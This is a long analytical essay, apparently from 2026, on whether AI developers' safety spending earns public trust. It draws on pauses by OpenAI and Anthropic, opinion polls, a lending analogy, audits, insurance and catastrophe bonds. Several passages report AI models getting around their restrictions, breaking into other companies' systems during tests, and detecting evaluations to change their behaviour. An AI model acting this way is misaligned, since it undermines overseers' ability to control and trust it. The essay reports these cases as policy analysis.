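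Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model is a closer match. Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches pointed out that this four-month delay was the subject of only a defensive post months later, while the six-week delay received a long essay and worldwide headlines. If publicity depends so little on how much a company gives up, the public will struggle to tell large sacrifices from small ones.

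### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed much more money than the investigation of the Hugging Face hack cost. In March 2026 it pledged to give away at least $1 billion within a year for life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". In May it announced the first $250 million, to address the economic disruption that AI is expected to cause. Tait's *Trust Is Not a Press Release* gives these figures and puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at around $130 billion, of which $1 billion is less than 1%.

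A grant is hard to take back once the Foundation has paid it, and the recipient can confirm that the money arrived. In both respects, it is better than most of the steps in the table. A grant for retraining workers may be evidence of benevolence, one of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust, but it does not change how OpenAI tests or guards its models.

Tait welcomed the money but argued that a company cannot earn trust by funding research into its own effects, because it chooses the questions and the researchers. Tait would prefer developers to fund independent bodies that can publish findings against them. That advice is sensible, though Tait runs such a body and so has an interest in it.

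### How people reacted

In July more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. After the August pauses, Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the letter had worked, and hoped that next time companies would act before a loss of control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step". Adler wanted outsiders to be able to predict and verify the pace of development, and thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent incidents.

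Some politicians wanted much more. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, responded to Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reported that safety experts thought Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances.

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but said that at other times it doesn't. He also found no explanation of why Amodei believed AI could be built safely, or why the company would notice if that stopped being true.

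The charge of self-interest came up as early as September, when Amodei first called for a slower pace. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers saw Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before the share sale, while others thought his plan did not go nearly far enough. Tech Trenches later argued in detail that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept appearing close to product launches or fundraising, and that a rich company could afford the rules it proposed more easily than a challenger could. Tech Trenches also contrasted Amodei's public proposals with a weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately in Congress. Under the draft, the government could ask a court to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

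The timing is the weakest part of this case. Anthropic released models in September and November, filed for its share sale in October and listed in November, so almost any announcement that autumn would have fallen near a commercial event. Tech Trenches conceded it could not prove anyone had planned the dates. The draft bill is stronger evidence because it shows what Anthropic asked for when it did not expect the public to read it.

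Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But he also says that recruits often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. This could improve the whole industry, but it also means that some of Anthropic's safety spending helps it recruit, which makes that spending less of a sacrifice.

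OpenAI seems to have expected the same suspicion. In July it reported that it had taken an unreleased model offline to build new safeguards, after the model had got around its restrictions. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the company kept the news off its main account because it feared looking self-promotional. A company can't get credit for a sacrifice that people don't hear about, but publicizing it may look like advertising.

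### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of spending

None of these reactions measures how much public trust changed. Anthropic's share price closed up 15.9% on the day of the November announcement. But as Tech Trenches noted, the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it. Shareholders also care mainly about profits, and they can be confident that a delay won't hurt the business without believing that the company will protect the public from its models.

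Even a good poll would have trouble separating the effect of the spending from the effect of the incidents. Suppose 40% of people trusted a developer before a break-in and 36% trusted it after the company responded. The break-in might have lowered trust by 10 points and the response raised it by 6, but the result would be the same if the break-in lowered trust by 4 points and the response had no effect. OpenAI described its pause, its new monitoring and the hack behind them in a single announcement, so many people would have heard about all three together.

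Anthropic's November delay avoids part of this problem if no incident prompted it. But Amodei announced it along with the staff transfers, the 14-day wait and five principles for legislation, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Much of the delay was still a promise then. A rise in trust could have come from the resources already committed, the promise of more, the call for regulation or the publicity around the listing.

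There is no good comparison group either. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first pauses within two weeks of each other. Google and Meta also had models that broke into other companies' systems, but they are older and far larger businesses, and people have many other reasons to trust or distrust them. No one outside the developers knows how much each would have spent on safety anyway.

These gaps also make it hard to judge whether the spending changed how the developers behaved. Unlike the Texas drillers in Boomhower's study, OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to act and what to disclose. If Congress imposed Amodei's waiting period on every leading developer on the same day, researchers still couldn't compare them with a similar company that was exempt.

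## What the public says about AI companies and safety spending

Opinion surveys found little public trust in AI companies before the slowdowns of 2026. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through the polling company YouGov's online panel. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. State and local governments got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

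Anthropic's totals include people who skipped a question or answered "don't know", so the other 85% did not all distrust AI companies. The sample is so large that chance could move the national figures by only about 0.6 points. Anthropic's sponsorship is a bigger concern, although an AI developer has little reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies. Anthropic chose the questions and presented the answers alongside its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models. That proposal looks better if Americans trust independent experts more than companies or governments.

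Many people also doubt the companies' motives. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June about the regulations that AI companies had proposed. Of the respondents, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and a third were not sure. The wording may have encouraged the cynical answer, which included the argument that the companies wanted to "favor established players and block competition". Still, anyone who finds that argument convincing could interpret a large safety budget the same way.

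Verasight also asked about a dispute between Anthropic and the American government over the safety of a new model. Among respondents, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. If most people know too little about a public dispute to have an opinion on it, few are likely to know what a developer spends on safety.

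In the same survey, 27% of respondents thought AI companies did more good than harm and 37% thought the opposite. Social media companies were viewed less favorably, at 16% and 51%. Some people evidently see benefits in what AI companies do but still don't want to leave the decisions to them.

### How much people want companies to spend

Just Capital, an American non-profit, polls the public about how companies should behave and sells companies a tool that shows how they measure up. It has asked the public, investors and executives three times what share of AI investment companies should spend on safety. Its first survey, between September and November 2025, covered 2,052 adults, 98 investors and analysts, and 111 executives (*American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment*, 2025). The second, in January 2026 (*Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and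 Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI*, 2026), and the third, in April (*Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI*, 2026), each covered 1,000 adults and about 100 people in each of the other two groups.

| Wave | Public | Investors | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Majority want more than 5% | 57% want more than 5% | Tended to plan 1% to 5% |
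| January 2026 | 59% want more than 5% | 49% want more than 5% | 30% want more than 5%; 66% say up to 5% |
| April 2026 | 59% want more than 5% | 56% want more than 5% | 54% say up to 5% |

The public consistently wanted more than most executives did. The changes among investors and executives between waves are much less certain. With about 100 people in each wave, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points. Just Capital called the fall among investors from 57% to 49% "a modest but real recalibration", but the samples are too small to show that it was real. The source of the investors also changed, from people who had registered for a charity's investment conference in the first wave to people recruited by a research firm in the later ones.

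The public samples changed too. The first represented all American adults, but the later ones left out people who neither used AI nor had an interest in it, about 28% of adults in January and 20% in April. The share of the public who expected AI to be good for society rose from 58% to 70% over the three waves, but the change in samples makes that rise hard to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked all adults a similar question for years, found no such improvement. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in the summer of 2023.

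It is also unclear what respondents thought 5% would buy. Just Capital (2025) wrote that 5% of AI investment would be "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which would require total investment of at least $4 trillion. In the later waves, the percentage excluded infrastructure. If a developer invests $20 billion in AI, including $15 billion in data centres and chips, 5% of the total is $1 billion, but 5% of the amount excluding infrastructure is only $250 million. Just Capital reported the answers in three bands: nothing, up to 5% and more than 5%. Respondents who did not know what a normal safety budget was may have based their answers on the options offered.

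"Safety" could also mean several things. When Just Capital interviewed executives, the head of technology at a medical device maker answered a question about safety investment by talking about protecting design documents. The executives came from organisations with at least 500 employees in many industries, so their answers show what businesses that use AI consider reasonable. They are little evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic plans to spend on controlling a powerful model.

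Nobody outside the companies can check whether a leading developer meets the 5% standard. In October 2025, Just Capital reported that the top developers and users of AI had not published what they spent on safety. In August 2026, it examined what 1,002 of the largest American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed on nine AI issues. According to Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 498 disclosed nothing on any of these issues, and only Salesforce covered all nine. The issues include board oversight, data protection and policies for preventing harm, but not safety spending.

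Just Capital has an interest in findings like these because it sells companies advice on meeting public expectations, and a wide gap between the public and executives makes that advice look more necessary. This doesn't suggest that it misreported the answers, but it is a reason to examine the questions closely.

### Rules, tests and outside reviewers

Other polls covered safeguards beyond a company's own assurances. In Verasight's June survey, 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent reviewers to evaluate those systems before release, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system that posed a risk. Support hardly differed by party. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans favoured independent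 review.

Verasight paid for this survey itself, according to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, and it gains publicity from striking results. Its questions on regulation offered no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to choose a side. The questions also mentioned no costs or other drawbacks, which made it easy to support requiring companies to do something sensible.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked a similar but more demanding question in a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It gave them arguments for and against mandatory safety tests before release and let them say they were not sure. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), puts support at 71% and opposition at 13%. Most of the gap between that 71% and Verasight's 89% may come from undecided voters, since about 85% of those who took a side were in favour.

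The institute also asked voters to choose between relying on companies and relying on the government. They preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. This is the clearest evidence in these polls that Americans do not want to depend on voluntary commitments. But the voluntary option was to let companies choose whether to submit models for testing, so these results do not show whether voters trust a safety budget more than a promise.

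The AI Policy Institute has an interest in the result. Its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* says that its founder set it up to advocate oversight of AI because of potential catastrophic risks. The questionnaire, in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), shows how this interest could have affected the answers. It describes the government-led option as officials setting "clear" standards, but uses no such adjective for the company-led option. Earlier questions had also mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons several times.

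Some of its other questions were more slanted. In one, 84% agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Voters could not support action by Congress without also agreeing that the risk was serious. In another, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This would require proof before a company acts, which a promise to stop later cannot provide. However, people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentioned no downside.

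A University of Pennsylvania survey suggests that such wording does not fully explain the demand for regulation. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, using a question that gave no arguments and described no dangers. It found that 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. The centre used a panel that recruits people by random selection, whereas the AI Policy Institute relied on people who had signed up to take surveys online.

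Support for safety weakens when people have to give something up, and not everyone who insists on safety in general wants companies to do the work first. Fathom, a non-profit that wants new institutions to govern AI and takes no corporate money, asked Americans about such trade-offs. In its *AI Governance*, independent experts and non-profits were again the most trusted to ensure safeguards, ahead of technology companies and federal agencies. But on children's safety, the public split between requiring companies to verify a product before launch and letting them release it sooner with continued monitoring.

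### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment can show which parts of a policy people care about, which is hard to learn from polls that ask about one policy at a time. Participants choose between packages whose features researchers set at random. Suppose one proposal for regulating AI aims at safety and comes from technology firms, while the other aims at innovation and comes from the government. Either difference could explain one person's choice. Over thousands of random pairings, though, the other features even out, so researchers can measure a feature's average effect as the difference between how often people choose proposals with it and without it.

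Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at Swedish universities, ran such an experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They registered their hypotheses before analysing the results. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Every proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally.

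People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Putting technology firms in charge instead of the government lowered the chance that people would choose a proposal by 2.9 points, and making the rules international raised it by 2.9. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between countries.

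| Country | Effect of aiming at safety instead of innovation | Effect of putting technology firms in charge instead of government |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 points | −5.2 points |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) |
| China | +1.3 (not significant) | −10.5 |

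The purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much as who wrote them. Based on the published estimates, people would choose national safety rules written by technology firms about 53% of the time, and national innovation rules written by the government about 44% of the time. This seems to conflict with the American polls, in which large majorities preferred government standards to company ones. But participants in the experiment were told what each proposal would strengthen, so they didn't have to judge whether the firms were sincere, which is the main question in practice when a company writes its own safety rules.

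The wording may also have favoured safety, since a promise to protect people from harm is more concrete than a promise of innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by describing both the benefits and dangers of AI before each set of choices. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were, if anything, slightly stronger among those who passed.

In the same experiment, respondents with more confidence in technology companies were more willing to let them regulate themselves, but even these respondents slightly preferred government authority. Confidence in technology companies was not significantly linked to support for regulation in general, so a developer that earned more trust would not necessarily face less demand for regulation.

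### Wanting safety spending and trusting the spender

Support for larger safety budgets is also only loosely related to trust. A person who thinks a chemical plant is dangerous may want its owner to buy more fire equipment without trusting the owner, while someone who trusts the owner completely may let the company choose its own budget. So the 59% who want companies to spend more than 5% on safety could include people with great confidence in AI companies and people with none.

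Combining two of the surveys suggests that most people who want more safety spending have little trust in AI companies. If 59% of people want more than 5% spent on safety and 15% trust AI companies to make decisions, then at least 44% want that spending but don't trust the companies this way. This calculation is rough because the two surveys covered different people, and Anthropic found that heavy users of AI trusted the companies more than others did.

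The answers also don't show how people would react if a company met the demand. Someone who wants 5% spent on safety might trust a company more on hearing that it had spent 6%. They might also disbelieve the figure, object to what the company counted as safety, or decide that it was only doing what it should have done already.

Just Capital came closest to asking whether resources committed to safety in advance earn more trust than promises, in an online poll of 1,000 American adults on 18 August 2026. In the poll, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. A slowdown would increase trust in AI models for 55% of respondents, and for 72% of those who used AI every day, by their own account. This is encouraging for a developer considering a delay. However, the question was about trust in the models, not in the companies that make them,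 and it did not distinguish between a slowdown that had already happened and one that a company had promised. People may also misjudge how they would react to a hypothetical slowdown.

None of these surveys measures whether people trust a developer more after learning that it has spent money on safety than after learning that it has promised to. Most also ended before the break-ins of July 2026 became public, so they cannot show how people reacted to the pauses that followed.

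A pollster could test fairly cheaply whether past safety spending earns more trust than a promise to spend. One random group of respondents would read that a developer had spent $1 billion on safety last year, another that it had promised to spend $1 billion next year, and a third would read nothing about spending. All three would answer the same questions about trust. Verasight used this method in June to ask about a different topic, a plan to give the public half of AI companies' stock. Support was 69% when the question attributed the plan to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders.

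Such a test would still not show whether people believe a developer's own claims about its spending. Respondents would probably accept the pollster's word that the company had spent the money, whereas most developers would be asking the public to believe a figure they had never published.

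## How lender-borrower trust differs from trust between AI developers and the public

A lender can check a borrower's finances by asking for accounts. It can also demand security, charge for the risk or refuse the loan, and it can go to court if the borrower stops paying. Most of the people an AI system could harm have few of these options, so the evidence from lending only partly applies to AI.

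| Question | Lender and borrower | Public and AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the exposed party choose the exposure? | Yes | Customers did, but most other people did not |
| Does it receive payment for the risk? | Yes, through interest | Not in proportion to the risk |
| Is there a contract and a court? | Both | A contract for customers only, and a court for some harms |
| Is default a plain event? | Usually | Often not |
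| Does the loss have a limit, and can money repair it? | Yes | For small harms, but not for catastrophes |
| Can the exposed party spread the risk? | Yes, over many borrowers | Hardly |
| Does the relation repeat? | Often | Yes in daily use, but perhaps not after a catastrophe |

### Choice, price and redress

A bank can refuse to lend to a borrower it considers too risky. People who distrust an AI developer can refuse to use its chatbot, but that doesn't protect them from a cyberattack that someone carries out with its model. Schneier compares depending on powerful AI companies to having to trust the local police because there is no other force in town.

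Lenders also charge for risk, as in the earlier example where a 10% chance of default required 11.1% interest. Many people gain from AI through cheaper services or better medicine, but their gains don't rise with the danger they face. Someone who never uses AI would be as exposed to an engineered pandemic as a daily user.

Investors and large business customers are much more like lenders than the rest of the public is. They choose their exposure, expect to profit from it and can negotiate terms. A developer could therefore give them good reason to trust it without giving the rest of the public any.

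A loan contract states what the borrower owes and when. A bystander has no contract with an AI developer and will usually have to prove in court that the developer was negligent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) lists three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe a party's conduct, a competent body can make that party explain its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. A loan contract that a court can enforce comes close to meeting all three.

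Rost compared six ways of governing AI and judged that leading developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. American regulation of medical devices that use AI scored well on accountability, partly because the regulator can recall a product. Rost acknowledges that one analyst assigned all the ratings, so they are a rough guide.

A lender can identify a missed loan payment by its date and amount. Establishing who caused an AI accident can take much more work, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for an AI insurance market. An investigator may have to rerun the original requests on the developer's model alone to see whether the fault lay in the model or in software a customer built around it. If malicious text on a web page misled the system, the page may have changed by the time anyone looks.

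### Losses and how to spread them

A lender can lose no more than the borrower owes, and money fully replaces the loss. Many AI accidents can be fixed too, such as a mistaken refund or a deleted program. But Trout and colleagues also consider attacks with biological weapons, and for comparison they estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone. No company could cover losses that large, and no payment could reverse the deaths.

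Lenders can also spread their risk. A bank with 1,000 independent loans, each with a 10% chance of default, can expect about 100 defaults and will seldom see fewer than 80 or more than 120, so it can set interest rates to cover the losses. The public can't spread its risk from AI this way. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and a flaw in one model could harm thousands of businesses at once.

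A bank can cover its losses on bad loans with the income from good ones, but careful AI developers cannot undo the damage from a catastrophe that another developer causes. Having more developers therefore would not necessarily make the public safer. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe would be 1% with one developer and nearly 10% with ten.

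The public learns less about the risk of rare disasters from repeated dealings with a developer than a lender learns about repayment from repeated dealings with a borrower. If one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 10% chance, the safer one gets through a year without a catastrophe 99% of the time and the more dangerous one 90% of the time, so a single year without one hardly distinguishes them. Even ten such years are only about 2.6 times as likely for the safer developer.

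### Collateral and safety spending

The most important difference is that collateral still exists when a borrower defaults and passes to the lender, while money spent on safety is gone by the time an accident happens. If a developer spends $1 billion on testing a model that then causes a disaster, the victims have no claim on that money, because it has already gone to salaries and computing power.

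Safety spending is closer to the money a borrower puts into its own project. Both can show that the spender takes the venture seriously, and both can make failure less likely. But a borrower's stake also absorbs losses that would otherwise fall on the lender, as the buyer's down payment did in the earlier house example. Safety spending doesn't protect the public in this way, because victims of an AI accident could claim only against the developer's remaining assets, which the spending has slightly reduced.

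So money spent on safety can signal care and lower the risk, but it does not compensate anyone. For very large harms, the public may still be better off with this spending than with a deposit for victims. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an accident that would cause 10,000 in harm, and a developer can halve that chance by spending 80 on safety. The expected harm falls from 200 to 100. If the developer instead deposited 80 to compensate victims, they would receive only 1.6 on average, and even after an accident the deposit would cover less than 1% of the harm. The deposit might also make the developer more careful, but 80 is a weak incentive for a company to which the public's trust is worth 1,000, as in the earlier example.

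If the accident would instead do only 100 worth of harm, halving its chance would save 1 on average, while the deposit would cover 80% of a victim's loss. Compensation is therefore a sensible aim for everyday accidents, but prevention matters far more for catastrophes.

A lender with good collateral doesn't need to know whether the borrower is diligent, because it can sell the collateral if the borrower defaults. Safety spending protects the public only if the developer spends the money well. The public therefore needs to know more about what the developer is doing than a secured lender needs to know about a borrower, but it has fewer ways to find out.

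### Where the analogy holds

Several of the methods lenders use besides collateral carry over to AI. A borrower that repays on time can get its next loan more cheaply, and a developer that keeps its commitments may find regulators and customers easier to deal with. But AI developers also share a reputation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, when contaminated baby formula put thousands of babies in hospital. Chinese consumers distrusted all domestic milk for at least a decade, regardless of the producer. A careful AI developer could similarly lose trust because of a rival's disaster, which gives it a reason to want its rivals monitored.

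Lenders often start with a small loan and lend more once the borrower has repaid it. A developer can similarly limit who first gets a new model. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model, Mozilla used it to find weaknesses in the Firefox browser and shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Brundage has proposed sharing information in a similar way, with each side sharing a little at first and more as the other reciprocates. A limited release protects the public less than a small loan protects a lender, though, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, as in the break-ins of July 2026, which happened during tests.

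Banks monitor borrowers through their accounts, and outsiders can monitor some of what AI developers do. For example, training an advanced model takes many chips, which are physical and can be tracked. The models themselves are harder to monitor. Rost points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access may not show how they would behave in use. An auditor counting the engineers who work on safety doesn't have this problem. Resources are easier to verify than results, which is an argument for asking developers to commit them.

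Lending has moved away from personal trust and towards what Schneier calls social trust. He notes that borrowers once needed to know a banker, whereas algorithms now make the decision and people have many more lenders to choose from. On this view, the public needs institutions that do for it what contracts, auditors and courts do for a lender, rather than personal familiarity with an AI developer.

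### Independent audits

The public can't see what an AI developer is doing, and an audit would help with this. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon adopt the second, at which auditors would rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

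Brundage and colleagues report that research across several industries consistently finds that audits make an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting does. This evidence is relevant but weaker than it sounds, because two of the four works they cite are about how investors respond to assurance, and another, Michael Power's book *The Audit Society*, is best known as a critique of auditing. Investors have a reason to read audit reports because their money is at stake, while most people will never read one. Still, the finding fits the surveys in which large majorities of Americans wanted independent review.

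The main objection is that an auditor may be lenient with the company that pays it. Arthur Andersen received $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Enron collapsed in a fraud that Andersen had not stopped. Self-certification can be worse. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

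In reply, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs in the industry and jobs auditing it. They also want an official body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, as an American board does for financial auditors. That would help but would not fully solve the problem, since the American board's inspectors still find audits in which the auditors just followed a checklist and risked missing serious problems. Several of the report's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models or promote auditing, so they have an interest in the idea.

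Auditors can also miss what a company leaves out. A company could show them a carefully tested model and hide another. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest rewards for employees who report omissions, and records that account for all the computing power a company has used.

### Evaluators inside the company

An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes its model. Evaluators who work inside the company could notice changes as they happen. Brundage and colleagues point to large banks and American nuclear plants, where regulators already use a similar arrangement. The agreements that OpenAI signed with METR, Apollo and others in November 2026 are a step toward placing evaluators inside AI companies.

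Evaluators may become too close to the people they watch, or avoid criticism for fear of losing access. Companies worry that every extra person with access to their secrets could leak them. Background checks and dividing the most sensitive material among several evaluators would reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to have secure access and funding whatever they find, so that they can stay independent.

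Outside evaluators of AI developers still lack the security that bank supervisors have. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their report, but an AI developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement with an evaluator. Outsiders may learn a lot about the four months Apollo spent at OpenAI, but the stay would be much better evidence if OpenAI could not choose whether another one followed.

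### Published safety budgets

A lender can see from a borrower's accounts how much of the borrower's own money has been put in. Just Capital found that leading developers did not publish what they spent on safety, so the public has no equivalent figure. Developers could provide one at little expense by publishing their safety budgets. This would also help outsiders check commitments like the minimum level of staff or investment that Williams and Freund suggested Anthropic set for its safety goals.

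The obvious objection is that companies would relabel other work as safety. Brundage and colleagues describe the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which people work to improve a measure once it becomes a target and neglect what it was meant to capture. Suppose a developer reports that 9% of its computing power goes to safety, but a third of this makes its chatbot better at following customers' instructions. An outsider who wants to know how much goes to safety work without an obvious commercial purpose should use 6%.

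Auditors could correct much of this. Brundage and colleagues list the information a developer might share with auditors, including computing records such as logs of how it allocated its chips and a comparison of declared and recorded use. Auditors would need to apply the same fixed definition of safety work to every company.

### Bonds and escrow

A deposit that a developer loses if it breaks its promise would penalize the developer and provide some compensation. The Texas drilling bonds changed companies' behaviour even though they covered less than 2% of clean-up costs. Patell and Guest considered similar deposits for governments.

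Escrow, in which a neutral party holds money until certain conditions are met, could also secure the safety work itself. A developer could give $1 billion to a trustee that would pay for safety research over four years, even if the company later lost interest. Committing the money up front would remove much of the time inconsistency that undermines promises of later action. Money spent on research would not be available to compensate victims.

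Someone has to decide whether a developer has broken its word or met the conditions for payment. A simple test, such as whether it published a safety report on time, is hard to dispute but is a poor measure of danger. A more relevant test, such as whether its model was "safe", could take years to litigate. One compromise is to attach deposits to specific duties that an auditor can check and leave broader questions of harm to the courts.

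A catastrophe bond would be the closest thing to true collateral for AI harms. Investors buy the bond, and a trust holds their money and uses it to pay claims if a specified disaster occurs. Otherwise, the investors get their money back, having earned high interest. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that large AI incidents may lead to a market in such bonds, and notes that the bonds provide money quickly after a disaster.

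No market in catastrophe bonds for AI risk has formed, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), because nobody has agreed on what should trigger a payout. An earthquake bond can pay out when a quake reaches a certain magnitude. The failure or withdrawal of an AI model is also easy to observe, but it may not match the losses people suffer. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive, because the full payout must sit in a trust from the start. They provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

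The money at risk in a catastrophe bond belongs to investors, so in Raub's terms the bond compensates victims without binding the developer, unless investors charge careless developers more. To do that, investors would have to know which developers are careless. Trout and colleagues conclude that the bonds cannot replace audits and safety standards, because someone still has to assess the risk before investors can price it.

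### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can pay victims, and it gives the insurer a financial reason to watch the developer. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be liable for catastrophes even if nobody can prove negligence. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it. The rule would also cover events that could easily have become catastrophes, so a developer could not escape liability just because it was lucky.

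Developers are unlikely to be well insured otherwise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on each claim. Better cover for a catastrophic AI risk might cost more than 10% of the maximum payout each year, compared with at most about 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. At 10%, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year.

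An insured developer has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more and refusing the worst. The company that insures American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases its prices partly on what it finds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a single insurer that the developers own together. It also recommends barring a developer from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the developer would then be insuring itself.

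The objection that insurers can't price or pay for such risks is harder to answer. Insurance works best when there are many independent risks, the loss is clear and its probability is known. An AI catastrophe may meet none of these conditions. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the pandemic surprised them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most cover any company can buy at about $20 billion. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

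Trout and colleagues propose handling the size of the loss by dividing it into layers. In the American scheme for nuclear accidents, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In an AI version, each developer would pay part of the cost of its rivals' accidents, so it would have a direct interest in how they behave.

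Trout (2024) suggests in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government should charge each developer a compulsory fee for the risk it creates of disasters too costly for anyone to pay for. The fee would rise with the risk, and some of the money would fund safety research. It would work a little like interest on a loan, because developers would pay for imposing the risk whether or not a disaster happened. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers, with a scoring system intended to reward honest answers. That system might discourage lying, but it could not correct the estimates if all the experts were wrong.

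Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has some co-authors who do too. Their case for more insurance deserves the same caution as a developer's case for trusting its own safety budget. The nuclear record supports their case better than theory alone does, but nuclear plants change slowly, and inspectors have had decades to learn how the plants fail.

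### Legal duties to resource safety

A law could require developers to fund safety work, so that they could not legally cut it when it became inconvenient. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a step towards this. Its signatories agree to give appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which can be enforced with fines.

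A developer can largely decide for itself how much counts as "appropriate." The public may not learn what it decided, because companies disclose some information under the code only to regulators or to businesses that use their models, as Brundage and colleagues note. They also find that existing rules generally require companies to have safety policies but seldom set a standard for how good those policies must be.

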